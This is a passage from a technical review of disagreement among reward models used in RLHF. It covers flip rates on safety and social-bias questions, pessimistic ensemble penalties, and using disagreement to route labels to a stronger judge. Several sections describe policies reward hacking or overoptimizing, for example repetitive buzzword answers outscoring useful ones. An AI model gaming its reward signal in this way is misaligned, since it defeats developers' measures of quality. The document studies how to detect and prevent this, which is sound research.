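The opposite argument is that reward models have converged on safety because developers have put so much effort into it. Accuracy figures by category give a rough test. If two models misrank shares e1 and e2 of the pairs in a category, the share on which they disagree is between |e1 − e2| and e1 + e2.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models on social questions and studied five in detail. The table gives the accuracy of two of the five, with the flip rates that those accuracies allow:

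| Test | Skywork-8B | Eurus-RM-7B | Possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe response | 92.2% | 84.0% | 8% to 24% |
| Following or breaking a social norm | 91.3% | 95.1% | 4% to 14% |
| Ethical reasoning | 71.8% | 72.1% | 0.3% to 56% |

The first two rows leave limited room for disagreement, but the amount varies by type of harm. On requests for hazardous information, Eurus-RM-7B and a third model, ArmoRM-8B, were each right at least 90.5% of the time, so they can disagree on at most 19% of pairs. On discrimination, each was right 76.4% of the time, so they could disagree on as many as 47%.

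These figures are not directly comparable with the 31% and 40% that Wang and colleagues found for ordinary prompts, so they don't show that safety prompts produce fewer flips. Wang and colleagues compared responses from a single policy, which are often similar, whereas each safety pair contains one safe response and one unsafe one, so most of the pairs are clear. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists borderline examples on which language models acting as annotators disagreed. One asked what it costs to bribe the referee of a girls' soccer match. Others paired an unsafe request with a safe response, or disguised compliance as a refusal.

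Another problem with the ethics row is that accuracy on two of its five parts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez found. In the part on everyday moral judgments, the most accurate model on the general benchmark ranked only 39% of properly matched pairs correctly with the original wording, but 99.6% when the prompt included an instruction. Many flips on such a test might therefore reflect how models handle an odd format.

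There is also some evidence against convergence. Banerjee and colleagues found wide variation on safety responses, as on every other category, among models that differed in little more than their starting values. Where models do agree, the reason may be their shared origins. Of the five that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail, three come from the Llama 3 family, and the developers of one trained it on data derived from another's. Models that agree for this reason may all be wrong, as were the five judges that rejected the same correct answers about former capitals.

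### Treatment of social groups

Questions about social groups provide the clearest examples of both patterns. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave the models 240 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the pronoun was female or male. Skywork-8B scored the female version higher in 27% of the pairs and Eurus-RM-7B in 65%, so the two models disagree on at least 38% of the pairs.

Those two models differ in accuracy on the general benchmark, scoring 92.8 and 83.2. But ArmoRM-8B, which scored 90.5, chose the female version in 51% of the pairs, so it still disagreed with Skywork-8B on at least 24% of them.

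Changing only the pronoun moved Skywork-8B's score by 1.25 points for the average occupation, so these pairs were not all near-ties for that model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1.25-point gap corresponds to a prediction that 78% of raters would prefer one version. However, adding an instruction to complete the text changed between 9% and 32% of each model's decisions. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore no larger than the change in a single model's decisions when the prompt is reworded.

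In a second test, the models chose between a stereotype and its opposite, and they mostly erred in the same direction. Of 16 purpose-built reward models, 12 significantly favored stereotypes about gender, and none favored the reverse. The same was true of stereotypes about occupations. On race, seven favored the stereotype and seven favored its opposite. Disagreement between models would therefore draw much more attention to the racial stereotypes than to the gender ones.

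A model's average across all the stereotypes can hide opposing preferences. Skywork-8B's average was close to neutral because its preference for gender and occupational stereotypes nearly canceled its preference against racial and religious ones.

Elle reported similar variety among seven older reward models. In one test question, a Christian and a Muslim were both seen fleeing a bombing, and the models had to score answers about who probably planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. One model never scored this kind of answer highest, while another tended to choose it even when the text settled the matter. These models differed a lot in general ability, so the result is little evidence of how much equally plausible models disagree. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

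### What ten models scored highest and lowest

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Each model scored every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in its vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 tokens for the models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3.

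The rankings were positively correlated for every pair of models, but their top and bottom ends could differ sharply. Of two models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a result of training against harmful answers and the second as a result of training for helpful ones. Both models, however, ranked ordinary names for minority groups near the bottom.

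The later study of inherited values compared the rankings of every pair of models to see what explained their similarity. Base model alone accounted for 27% of the variance in the rank differences. Position on the RewardBench leaderboard was a much stronger predictor, and the two together explained 80% of the variance in similarity, with base model adding little. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample, though, because models with neighboring ranks usually shared a base model. The three large Gemma-based models held ranks 2, 3 and 5, and the six Llama-based ones held ranks between 10 and 20.

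Christian and colleagues then compared the models with a human ranking from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They had the models score more than 7,000 of the same items. The average Kendall's tau was 0.55 between two models but only 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two models would order about 22% of pairs differently, compared with about 35% for a model and the website's visitors.

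"Black people" came roughly 200th in the human ranking. Its average rank among the ten models was 6,591, so at least eight of them must have put it in the bottom half. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that raters reject, so models learn to penalize the names themselves. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they could look at pictures, but neither fact seems likely to explain a gap this large. Because most of the models ranked the term low, a developer who compared them only with each other would have missed most of the gap.

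Scores also depended on whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. When it asked for the best, scores varied more with how positive a word was than with how negative it was. When it asked for the worst, this pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. Raters normally pick the better of two responses rather than the worse, and Christian and colleagues worry that this leaves reward models poor at telling bad responses apart. If they are right, scores would often be close when a policy has only bad options, such as two harmful answers of differing severity.

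Like the later study's one-word answers, these results don't show how often the models would choose different answers to a real question about any of these groups.

### Political and cultural questions

Early work on politics found that reward models agreed more than they conflicted. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared reward models' scores for matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Nearly all models favored the left-leaning statements, and larger models favored them more strongly. On taxes, however, right-leaning statements scored higher.

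Finished chat models show a similar lean. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models tested scored left of center on standard questionnaires. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63% of 1,540 survey questions.

Two models can share a political lean and still disagree on many questions. If each sided with Democrats on 60% of questions and their choices were otherwise independent, they would take different sides on 48%. Without that independence, they could differ on as many as 80%. The chat models also shifted to the right when the user appeared to be a conservative Republican, and those furthest to the left shifted the most. Reward models may behave differently, but a test that doesn't identify the user could miss disagreements that appear when the user is known.

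Elle compared models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups. How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They agreed most on income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), much less on ethnic groups (0.30), and hardly at all on citizenship groups (0.05).

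Part of this pattern may come from the method, which turns scores into percentages in a way that depends on their scale. A model whose scores barely differ gives every answer about the same percentage, so it will look closest to groups with evenly divided opinions.

Better data should reduce some of the disagreement on cultural questions. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that balances the preferences of different communities. In tests covering seven countries, it improved reward models for minority groups by up to 7 points over the baseline. The baseline had evidently failed to learn some preferences that were present in the data.

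### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how disagreement between equally plausible reward models varies with the harm a mistake would cause. For medical and legal advice, there is hardly any evidence, even indirect. The closest comes from medical classifiers. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for the same patient. Larger models conflicted less because they were more accurate. However, reading a scan is a very different task from comparing two paragraphs of advice, as a reward model does.

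Based on the evidence, concentration is probably below 1 for blatantly unsafe requests and above 1 for borderline refusals and some questions about social groups.

An experiment to test this would use perhaps six reward models with nearly equal held-out accuracy, some differing only in their seeds and others in their base models or preference data. The prompts would cover ordinary requests and each kind of high-stakes question. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) provides a test set for ten cultures that could supply the prompts on cultural values and safety. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 18% and 12% requires about 550 prompts in each group.

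A study could have one policy write ten responses to every prompt, as in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, so that the pairs are as hard to tell apart as they are in use. Before anyone sees the scores, people with the relevant knowledge, such as pharmacists for drug questions, would rate how much harm each response would do if given in place of the best one. The study could then report the concentration of disagreement for each topic, with and without matching on margins, along with the large-margin flips and the regret weighted by harm. Its intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, because the 45 pairs from one prompt are not independent. Rewording each prompt would show how often a model reverses its own choices, which is the baseline for judging how often two models differ.

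The experts should also label a random sample of high-stakes pairs on which all six models agree. If they found no mistakes in 300 such pairs, the true rate of shared error would probably be below 1%. Without that sample, a low concentration of disagreement on high-stakes questions could mean that safety training has worked, or that all six models have learned the same mistake.

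## Penalizing reward where the models disagree

The most direct way to use disagreement between reward models is to lower the reward for responses on which they disagree, an approach researchers call pessimism. If one faulty model overrates a response, that response still gets a low reward unless the other models also rate it highly. Pessimism can't protect against an error that all the models share.

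### Rules for combining scores

Suppose a developer has K reward models and has centered their scores within each prompt. Let r̄ be the mean of the K scores for a response, s their standard deviation, and λ a number the developer chooses. The common rules are:

- the mean, r̄
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the K scores
- the variance penalty, r̄ − λs²
- the lower confidence bound, r̄ − λs

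Averaging the scores reduces errors that differ between models, but it isn't pessimistic. If one model in five overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2. Taking the minimum discards that model's score, but becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, the minimum is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three models, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

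The right λ for the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The lower confidence bound avoids this problem, and its λ is easier to interpret. If the errors are normally distributed and s measures their size correctly, the true reward exceeds r̄ − 1.64s in 95% of cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies such a bound to best-of-n selection. It proves that, with high probability, the reward lost through these selections shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of preference data, so halving the loss takes about four times as much data.

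If eight of ten models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2, the mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2, the variance is 2.56 and the standard deviation is 1.6. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives −0.08, and the lower confidence bound with λ = 1 gives −0.4. If all ten models score another response 0, a system that uses the mean will choose the first response, while one that uses the minimum, the variance penalty or the lower confidence bound will choose the second.

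### One formula behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of a single formula:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E is an average over the plausible reward models and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The formula comes from letting an adversary reweight the models to minimize the weighted average score plus β times the KL distance between the new weights and the original ones. The adversary does best by multiplying each model's weight by a factor proportional to exp(−r/β), and r̃ is the resulting minimum. In the example, the two models that score the response −2 together start with 20% of the weight and end up with 40% at β = 4 and 93% at β = 1.

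When β is very large, changing the weights costs too much and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring model and r̃ approaches the minimum. If the plausible scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

μ − σ²/(2β)

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), so the developer no longer has to tune λ separately. The two versions give these rewards for the example:

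| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 1 the normal approximation gives too high a reward, because it doesn't capture how far the two low scores lie from the other eight. At β = 0.25 the reward is much too low, falling below every model's score. If all ten models score another response −2.5, the approximation at β = 0.25 selects that response even though every model prefers the first. The mean, the minimum and the exact formula can never reverse a unanimous ranking, but a penalty on the variance or the standard deviation can if λ is large enough.

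Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles, partly because one very low score can dominate the exact formula at small β. A simple safeguard would be to stop the penalized reward from falling below the lowest score in the ensemble.

Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy for model k alone multiplies a response's weight by exp(r_k/β). Optimizing for the mean score multiplies the weight by the geometric mean of these factors, and optimizing for the pessimistic score r̃ multiplies it by their harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to small values. In the example with β = 1, eight models give a factor of 7.4 and two give 0.14, so the geometric mean is 3.3 and the harmonic mean is 0.63. Relative to a response that every model scores 0, optimizing for the mean more than triples the disputed response's weight, while optimizing for r̃ cuts it by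 more than a third.

Pessimism comes from a decision to guard against the worst plausible reward models, and doesn't follow from probability theory alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version, β log E[exp(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises the reward. In the example, it gives 1.78 at β = 1, above the mean of 1.2. How strongly to guard against the worst models is a further choice, since the β in the pessimistic formula need not equal the weight of the KL penalty. The paper uses the same value for both for simplicity.

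### The first experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models. They followed the setup of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most experiments used proxy reward models with only 44 million. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments, they also reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

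In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. None of the three rules tested (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) led to overoptimization with clean labels, and only the mean did with noisy labels. Four or five models worked better than three, and most reasonable values of λ gave similar results.

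Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum reward or a variance penalty reduced it, but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, this took a KL penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. These methods were therefore useful mainly because they let the policy move further from its starting point before quality fell.

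Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. This confirms that the policy responded to the penalty, but lower variance doesn't by itself mean better answers.

### Smaller gains with human preferences

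Eisenstein and colleagues reached more negative conclusions using human preference labels. In best-of-n selection of summaries, averaging the scores of models with different pretraining seeds raised the win rate only from 85.3% to 90%.

Changing the rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The more pessimistic rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models for summarization. The rules may have differed so little because the ensemble members made mostly the same errors.

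When PaLM 2 rather than a reward model judged the results, ensembles were significantly better than single models for both summaries and assistant replies. Pretraining ensembles, whose members have different pretraining seeds, were significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles, whose members share one, for summaries but not for assistant replies.

During reinforcement learning, the evaluation model's score sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most often with single reward models, but also often with fine-tuning ensembles. It happened with pretraining ensembles only when the reward models were the smallest size.

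Two differences in design could explain why Coste and colleagues found ensembles more effective than Eisenstein and colleagues did. Coste and colleagues used random label errors, which didn't lead all five models to favor the same feature, whereas human preference data led the models to favor longer summaries. They also measured quality during training, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. A policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its KL distance.

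### One worst case for the whole policy

The minimum can be harsher than any plausible reward model. Suppose model 1 scores long answers 2 and short answers 0, and model 2 does the reverse. The minimum is 0 for every answer because it combines model 2's low score for long answers with model 1's low score for short ones, though neither model scores both low. A policy that writes equal numbers of long and short answers therefore averages 0 under the minimum but 1 under either model.

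Zhang and colleagues, whose embedding formula measures how unfamiliar a response is, designed adversarial policy optimization to avoid this. The method searches a confidence region around the trained reward model for the model that is worst for the policy's responses as a whole, then trains the policy to do better under that model. They prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each response by its own uncertainty.

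The method also compares the policy with a set of reference responses, such as answers that people rated as good. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The worst case lowers the policy's estimated advantage over the reference responses by

b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where M summarizes the embeddings in the preference data and b sets the size of the confidence region. This is the uncertainty of a gap, so any uncertainty that affects the policy's responses and the reference responses equally cancels. A response can even earn a bonus for being unlike the policy's other responses, if it brings the average back toward the reference.

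Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Llama models, using reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 and human labelers compared the responses. The table shows how often the new method won and lost. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Assistant dialogue: won | Lost | Summaries: won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31% | 20% | 75% | 18% |
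| The same, with reference responses | 35.5% | 25% | 55% | 39% |
| Penalty on each response, using the embedding formula | 36% | 24.5% | 67% | 30% |
| Penalty on each response, using three reward models | 43% | 30.5% | 77% | 20% |

Much of the advantage on summaries came from the reference responses. When ordinary reinforcement learning also used them, the new method's lead fell from 57 points to 16. On dialogue, where the reference responses varied in quality, they made little difference to the lead. The comparison with the three-model ensemble is also uneven, because each of its members had 3 billion parameters and the new method's reward model had 7 billion. These results support considering the policy as a whole, but they don't show how much doing so contributes on its own.

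### Limiting the policy instead of the reward

Banerjee and colleagues leave the score alone and change the KL penalty. Their method multiplies the penalty on each response by the variance σ² of the reward models' scores, so that a response earns

r(x, y) − βσ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The policy stops changing when this quantity has the same value, c(x), for every response to a prompt. Solving for the policy gives

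π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − c(x))/(βσ²(x, y)))

Banerjee and colleagues state the result without the constant c(x). The constant would cancel under an ordinary KL penalty, but it doesn't here because the formula divides it by a different variance for each response.

At β = 1, a response that scores 2 points above c becomes 7.4 times as likely if its variance is 1, but only 1.6 times as likely if its variance is 4. A response that scores 2 points below c falls to 14% of its original probability if its variance is 1, and to 61% if its variance is 4. High uncertainty therefore keeps a response's probability closer to its original value, whether its score is high or low. Subtracting a penalty would push an uncertain response down in both cases.

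In a simulation with three possible answers and known variances, the method cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. The improvement was smaller but substantial when the variances were estimated. Banerjee and colleagues also trained 80 GPT-2 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the weighted one, using their ensemble of ten reward models, and evaluated them with a larger reward model. Average quality was statistically the same, at 0.31 and 0.34, but the variance of the results fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that did worse than the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%.

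The variance of the ten models' scores was at least 3 on the RewardBench responses described earlier. If it was similar here, weighting the KL penalty by the variance made the penalty several times stronger overall. An ordinary KL penalty of the same average strength might also have made the results more consistent, but the study didn't test one. The study also used GPT-2, which is a very old and small model. Tests on newer models with up to 7 billion parameters gave similar results, but they used ranges of marks from prompted language models instead of an ensemble.

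*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't measure disagreement. It gives the reward model a second output, which learns to predict the next token of the responses in the preference data. A token is unsupported if it could not plausibly follow the text so far in that data. During reinforcement learning, the method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the value of other tokens unchanged. In theory, an unsupported token has a probability of zero, but a neural network rarely predicts exactly zero, so the developer has to set a cutoff.

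The distinction identified less reliable scores. In tests with a gold model built on Llama 3, the proxy ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly when the responses contained only supported tokens, and 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. Policies trained with the restriction reached the highest gold scores with all three sizes of proxy, from 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, including the minimum and the variance penalty with four reward models. However, the method assumes that the reward model is reliable wherever it has data. If the raters consistently overlooked a drug interaction, an answer that omits the warning would contain only supported tokens.

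### Tests with newer training methods

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares them with one another. It reinforces each response in proportion to its advantage,

(r − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example in which one unreliable score affects the whole group. Four responses answer a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise and useful one scores 8, a repetitive one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, and the group's mean is 9. The useful response has an advantage of −0.15, so training makes it less likely, while the repetitive one has an advantage of 1.66.

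Dividing by σ can also amplify trivial disagreements. In a group of two responses, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 3 points or by 0.01. If two reward models ranked a pair of wedding toasts in opposite orders, each by a margin of 0.01, they would push the policy in opposite directions as strongly as if the margins were 3 points.

Pan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of plausible scores, then give responses with wide ranges less influence when calculating advantages. They report less reward hacking and better responses than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets. A wide range can reflect disagreement among raters as well as missing evidence. The ranges have a statistical guarantee, but it assumes that new responses resemble the calibration data, which becomes less true as the policy is optimized.

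*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines whether changes in the reward model's parameters could reverse the sign of a response's advantage. This is close to counting decision flips, because the sign determines whether training encourages or discourages the response. A wide spread of scores matters less if every plausible model still gives the response a positive advantage.

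In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a lower confidence bound for best-of-n selection, using a different measure of uncertainty. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A large prediction error indicates an unusual answer, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. The network learned only from school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy at n = 512 on such problems and on two harder benchmarks.

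| Test | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school mathematics, accuracy with the reward model alone had peaked at 79.3% before it fell. The penalty beat that peak, so it also improved on the best result from stopping early. On the harder benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best, and the penalty helped mainly because the reward model's selections were so poor. These results support pessimism about unusual responses, but they don't show that disagreement between reward models would identify the same responses.

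### Good answers that look unusual

A pessimistic system may reject an excellent answer because the preference data contains nothing like it. Suppose a novel answer has an average score of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and a familiar answer has an average score of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty lowers the novel answer's score to 1 and the familiar answer's to 1.98, so the system chooses the familiar answer.

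Whether this is a mistake depends on how much true quality varies between answers. If quality is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation τ, the expected quality of an answer with score r and error variance σ² is

r · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

With τ = 1, the novel answer has an expected quality of 0.6 and the familiar one 1.9, so even a developer who doesn't mind risk should choose the familiar answer. With τ = 4, the figures are 2.4 and 2.0, and the penalty rejects the answer that is better on average. Pessimism therefore does the most harm when a policy can produce answers far better than its usual ones, which developers hope for on hard problems.

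Yu and colleagues similarly criticize methods that keep the selected responses as a group close to the policy's usual output, because these methods penalize all unusual responses, including good ones. Their own penalty is more selective because it builds on features that the reward model uses, though an original and correct solution could still have a large prediction error. With features from a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% on school mathematics. On the same problems, one series of tests reached 81.0% when selection used both the reward and the penalty, and 79.8% with the penalty alone, so choosing only the most typical answer slightly lowered accuracy.

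The restriction to supported tokens has a similar drawback. Dai and colleagues found that it let a policy move further from its starting point before the gold score fell than an ordinary KL penalty did. It should therefore preserve some good answers that a KL penalty would block, but only those in language the preference data supports. An answer that names a drug approved after the raters finished, for example, might contain unsupported tokens.

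Average scores in these experiments mostly improved with pessimism, so the harmful responses it blocked probably outweighed the good ones it rejected. But none of the studies counted the good responses that were rejected. Researchers could count them using mathematics problems with known solutions, and check whether the penalty rejects correct solutions more often when they use a rare method than when they use a common one.

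### Minority preferences

Pessimism can also affect people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Suppose a developer trains eight reward models on the majority's labels and two on a minority's. The models score three answers as follows:

| Answer | Majority models | Minority models | Mean | Pessimistic formula, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority favorite | 2 | −2 | 1.2 | −0.46 |
| Minority favorite | −2 | 2 | −1.2 | −1.78 |
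| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that uses the mean chooses the majority's favorite answer, while one that uses the pessimistic formula chooses the neutral answer. The minority never gets its favorite, which supports the objection that pessimism suppresses minority preferences. But the minority is still better off than under the mean, because it avoids an answer it strongly dislikes. The majority is worse off because it loses its favorite. If the system uses the minimum, even one dissenting model in a hundred could be enough to cause this outcome.

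This protection depends on reward models that represent the minority. If all ten models learn from the combined labels, they may all give the majority's favorite a high score. They will then disagree little, and the penalty will not protect the minority.

The objection is stronger against methods that deliberately penalize disagreement among people. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward both when the models in an ensemble disagree and when human ratings vary widely. More labels can shrink the discount for disagreement between models, but not necessarily the discount for varied ratings. An answer that some people value highly and others dislike would still be discounted, no matter how well the developer understood both groups.

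The prompted version of the method from Banerjee and colleagues raises the same problem, because it asks a language model for a wider range of scores when the population is likely to disagree. The KL penalty is then strongest on contested answers, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy on them. The reference policy already favors some answers over others, so staying close to it preserves those preferences and is not neutral.

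A developer can avoid part of the problem by calculating the penalty separately for each group, using several reward models trained on that group's labels. Disagreement among a group's models then indicates a lack of evidence about what that group wants. The developer still has to decide how to weight the groups.

### Could pessimism make reward hacking worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox*, published in June 2026, reports that conservative training made later reward hacking worse. This would be a serious argument against ensemble penalties if it applied to them. The study first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy by DPO with three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference. It then trained each resulting policy by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with the mean score of three reward models as the reward.

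The study measured damage as the gap between the reward models' score and actual accuracy, each divided by its starting value. The total gap, summed over the periods of training when it was positive, was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. Average disagreement between the reward models also rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

The study measures disagreement between the reward models but doesn't test a penalty on it. "Conservatism" in the study means a high β during DPO, before the reward models are used. In the second stage, the policy maximizes the mean score, with nothing subtracted for disagreement. If the most conservative policy did exploit answers on which the reward models disagreed, that would be a reason to try a penalty.

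The evidence for the paradox itself is also thin. The study calls the relationship a perfect and statistically significant rank correlation, but three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The study reports no repeated runs. The weight of the KL penalty in the second stage also rose with β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting policies.

The measure of damage is even harder to trust. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million, probably because the measured starting accuracy was zero and the formula divided by a tiny constant instead. The gap was mostly negative, which by the study's definition means that accuracy had grown more than the reward models' score, relative to their starting values. The paper interprets this as the opposite, a sign that the score overstated accuracy. It also leaves the negative periods out of the total, which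 makes the run with the lowest β look safer than the others, although its gap fluctuated the most.

The proposed explanation is that a high β narrows the range of the policy's answers, making them easier to exploit. But the variety of the policies' output, measured by entropy, was nearly identical in all three cases. The study's proof, which is meant to show that entropy falls as β rises, also shows instead that entropy rises or stays the same.

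Testing whether a penalty on disagreement backfires would require running the second stage with and without the penalty, from the same starting policies and with several random seeds. Researchers could then compare accuracy directly, without dividing by the starting value.

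## Using disagreement to ask, hold back or stop

A penalty lowers the reward for a disputed response without anyone finding out whether the response was good. A developer can instead leave the scores unchanged and use disagreement to decide whether to ask a person or a stronger judge, drop the example from training, keep the policy close to the reference policy on that prompt, or stop the run.

### When a label is worth its price

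Suppose a label costs 1 and always settles which response is better. Without the label, the system makes the wrong choice with probability p, and the mistake costs C. Asking pays when

p · C > 1

If the chance of a wrong choice is 30% when the reward models disagree and 3% when they agree, the expected costs of not asking are:

| | An error costs 5 | An error costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 1.5: ask | 60: ask |
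| Models agree | 0.15: proceed | 6: ask |

With these error rates, disagreement affects whether to get a label only when the cost of an error is between 3.3 and 33. Below 3.3, a label isn't worth getting even when the models disagree, and above 33, it is worth getting even when they agree.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts. An error costs 200 on each of the 500 high-stakes prompts and 5 on each of the others. The models disagree on 120 of the high-stakes prompts and 1,080 of the others. The rule calls for labels on all 500 high-stakes prompts and on the 1,080 disputed ordinary ones. The labels cost 1,580 and the remaining errors about 1,260, for a total of about 2,840. If the developer asks only about disputed prompts, they need 380 fewer labels, but errors on the high-stakes prompts where the models agreed cost an expected 2,280. If there isn't enough money for every label, undisputed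 high-stakes prompts should come before disputed ordinary ones, because labeling them saves an expected 6 each rather than 1.5.

The error rates must be estimated from labeled cases. If 9 of 300 undisputed cases are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%. Asking about such cases could then become worthwhile when an error is anywhere from about 18 to 70 times as bad as having to ask.

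Real labels can be wrong. If the person or judge giving them is wrong with probability e on the same cases, asking is worthwhile only when (p − e) · C exceeds the price of the label. A judge with a 5% error rate would make decisions on undisputed cases worse, however serious an error is, because it would replace a 3% chance of error with a 5% chance. A label added to the training data can also improve later decisions, which the rule doesn't count.

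### Asking a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 6,800 human preferences to compare two responses directly, which avoids the arbitrary constant in single scores. The model's uncertainty is low for pairs that resemble the training data and high for unfamiliar ones, so the study tests asking under uncertainty in general, not ensemble disagreement. When the uncertainty passed a threshold, the system sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. As a control, they sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

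| Pairs sent to the judge | All pairs: uncertain ones sent | All pairs: random ones sent | Safety pairs: uncertain ones sent | Safety pairs: random ones sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

Sending the judge the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs achieved 4.3 points of the 5-point gain from sending it every pair. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but in about 540 seconds the system still reached 90.6% by sending those, compared with 89.1% by sending random pairs.

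On safety, however, random selection did better at the two larger budgets. This could be noise, since random selection also beat the judge alone, and sending uncertain pairs did better on the safety pairs of a harder benchmark, RM-Bench (92.7% to 91.6%). But safety accuracy on RewardBench barely changed as the system sent more uncertain pairs. We would expect this if the model was confident in most of its safety errors. In such cases, the ask-or-proceed rule recommends getting a label because of the stakes, whatever the uncertainty.

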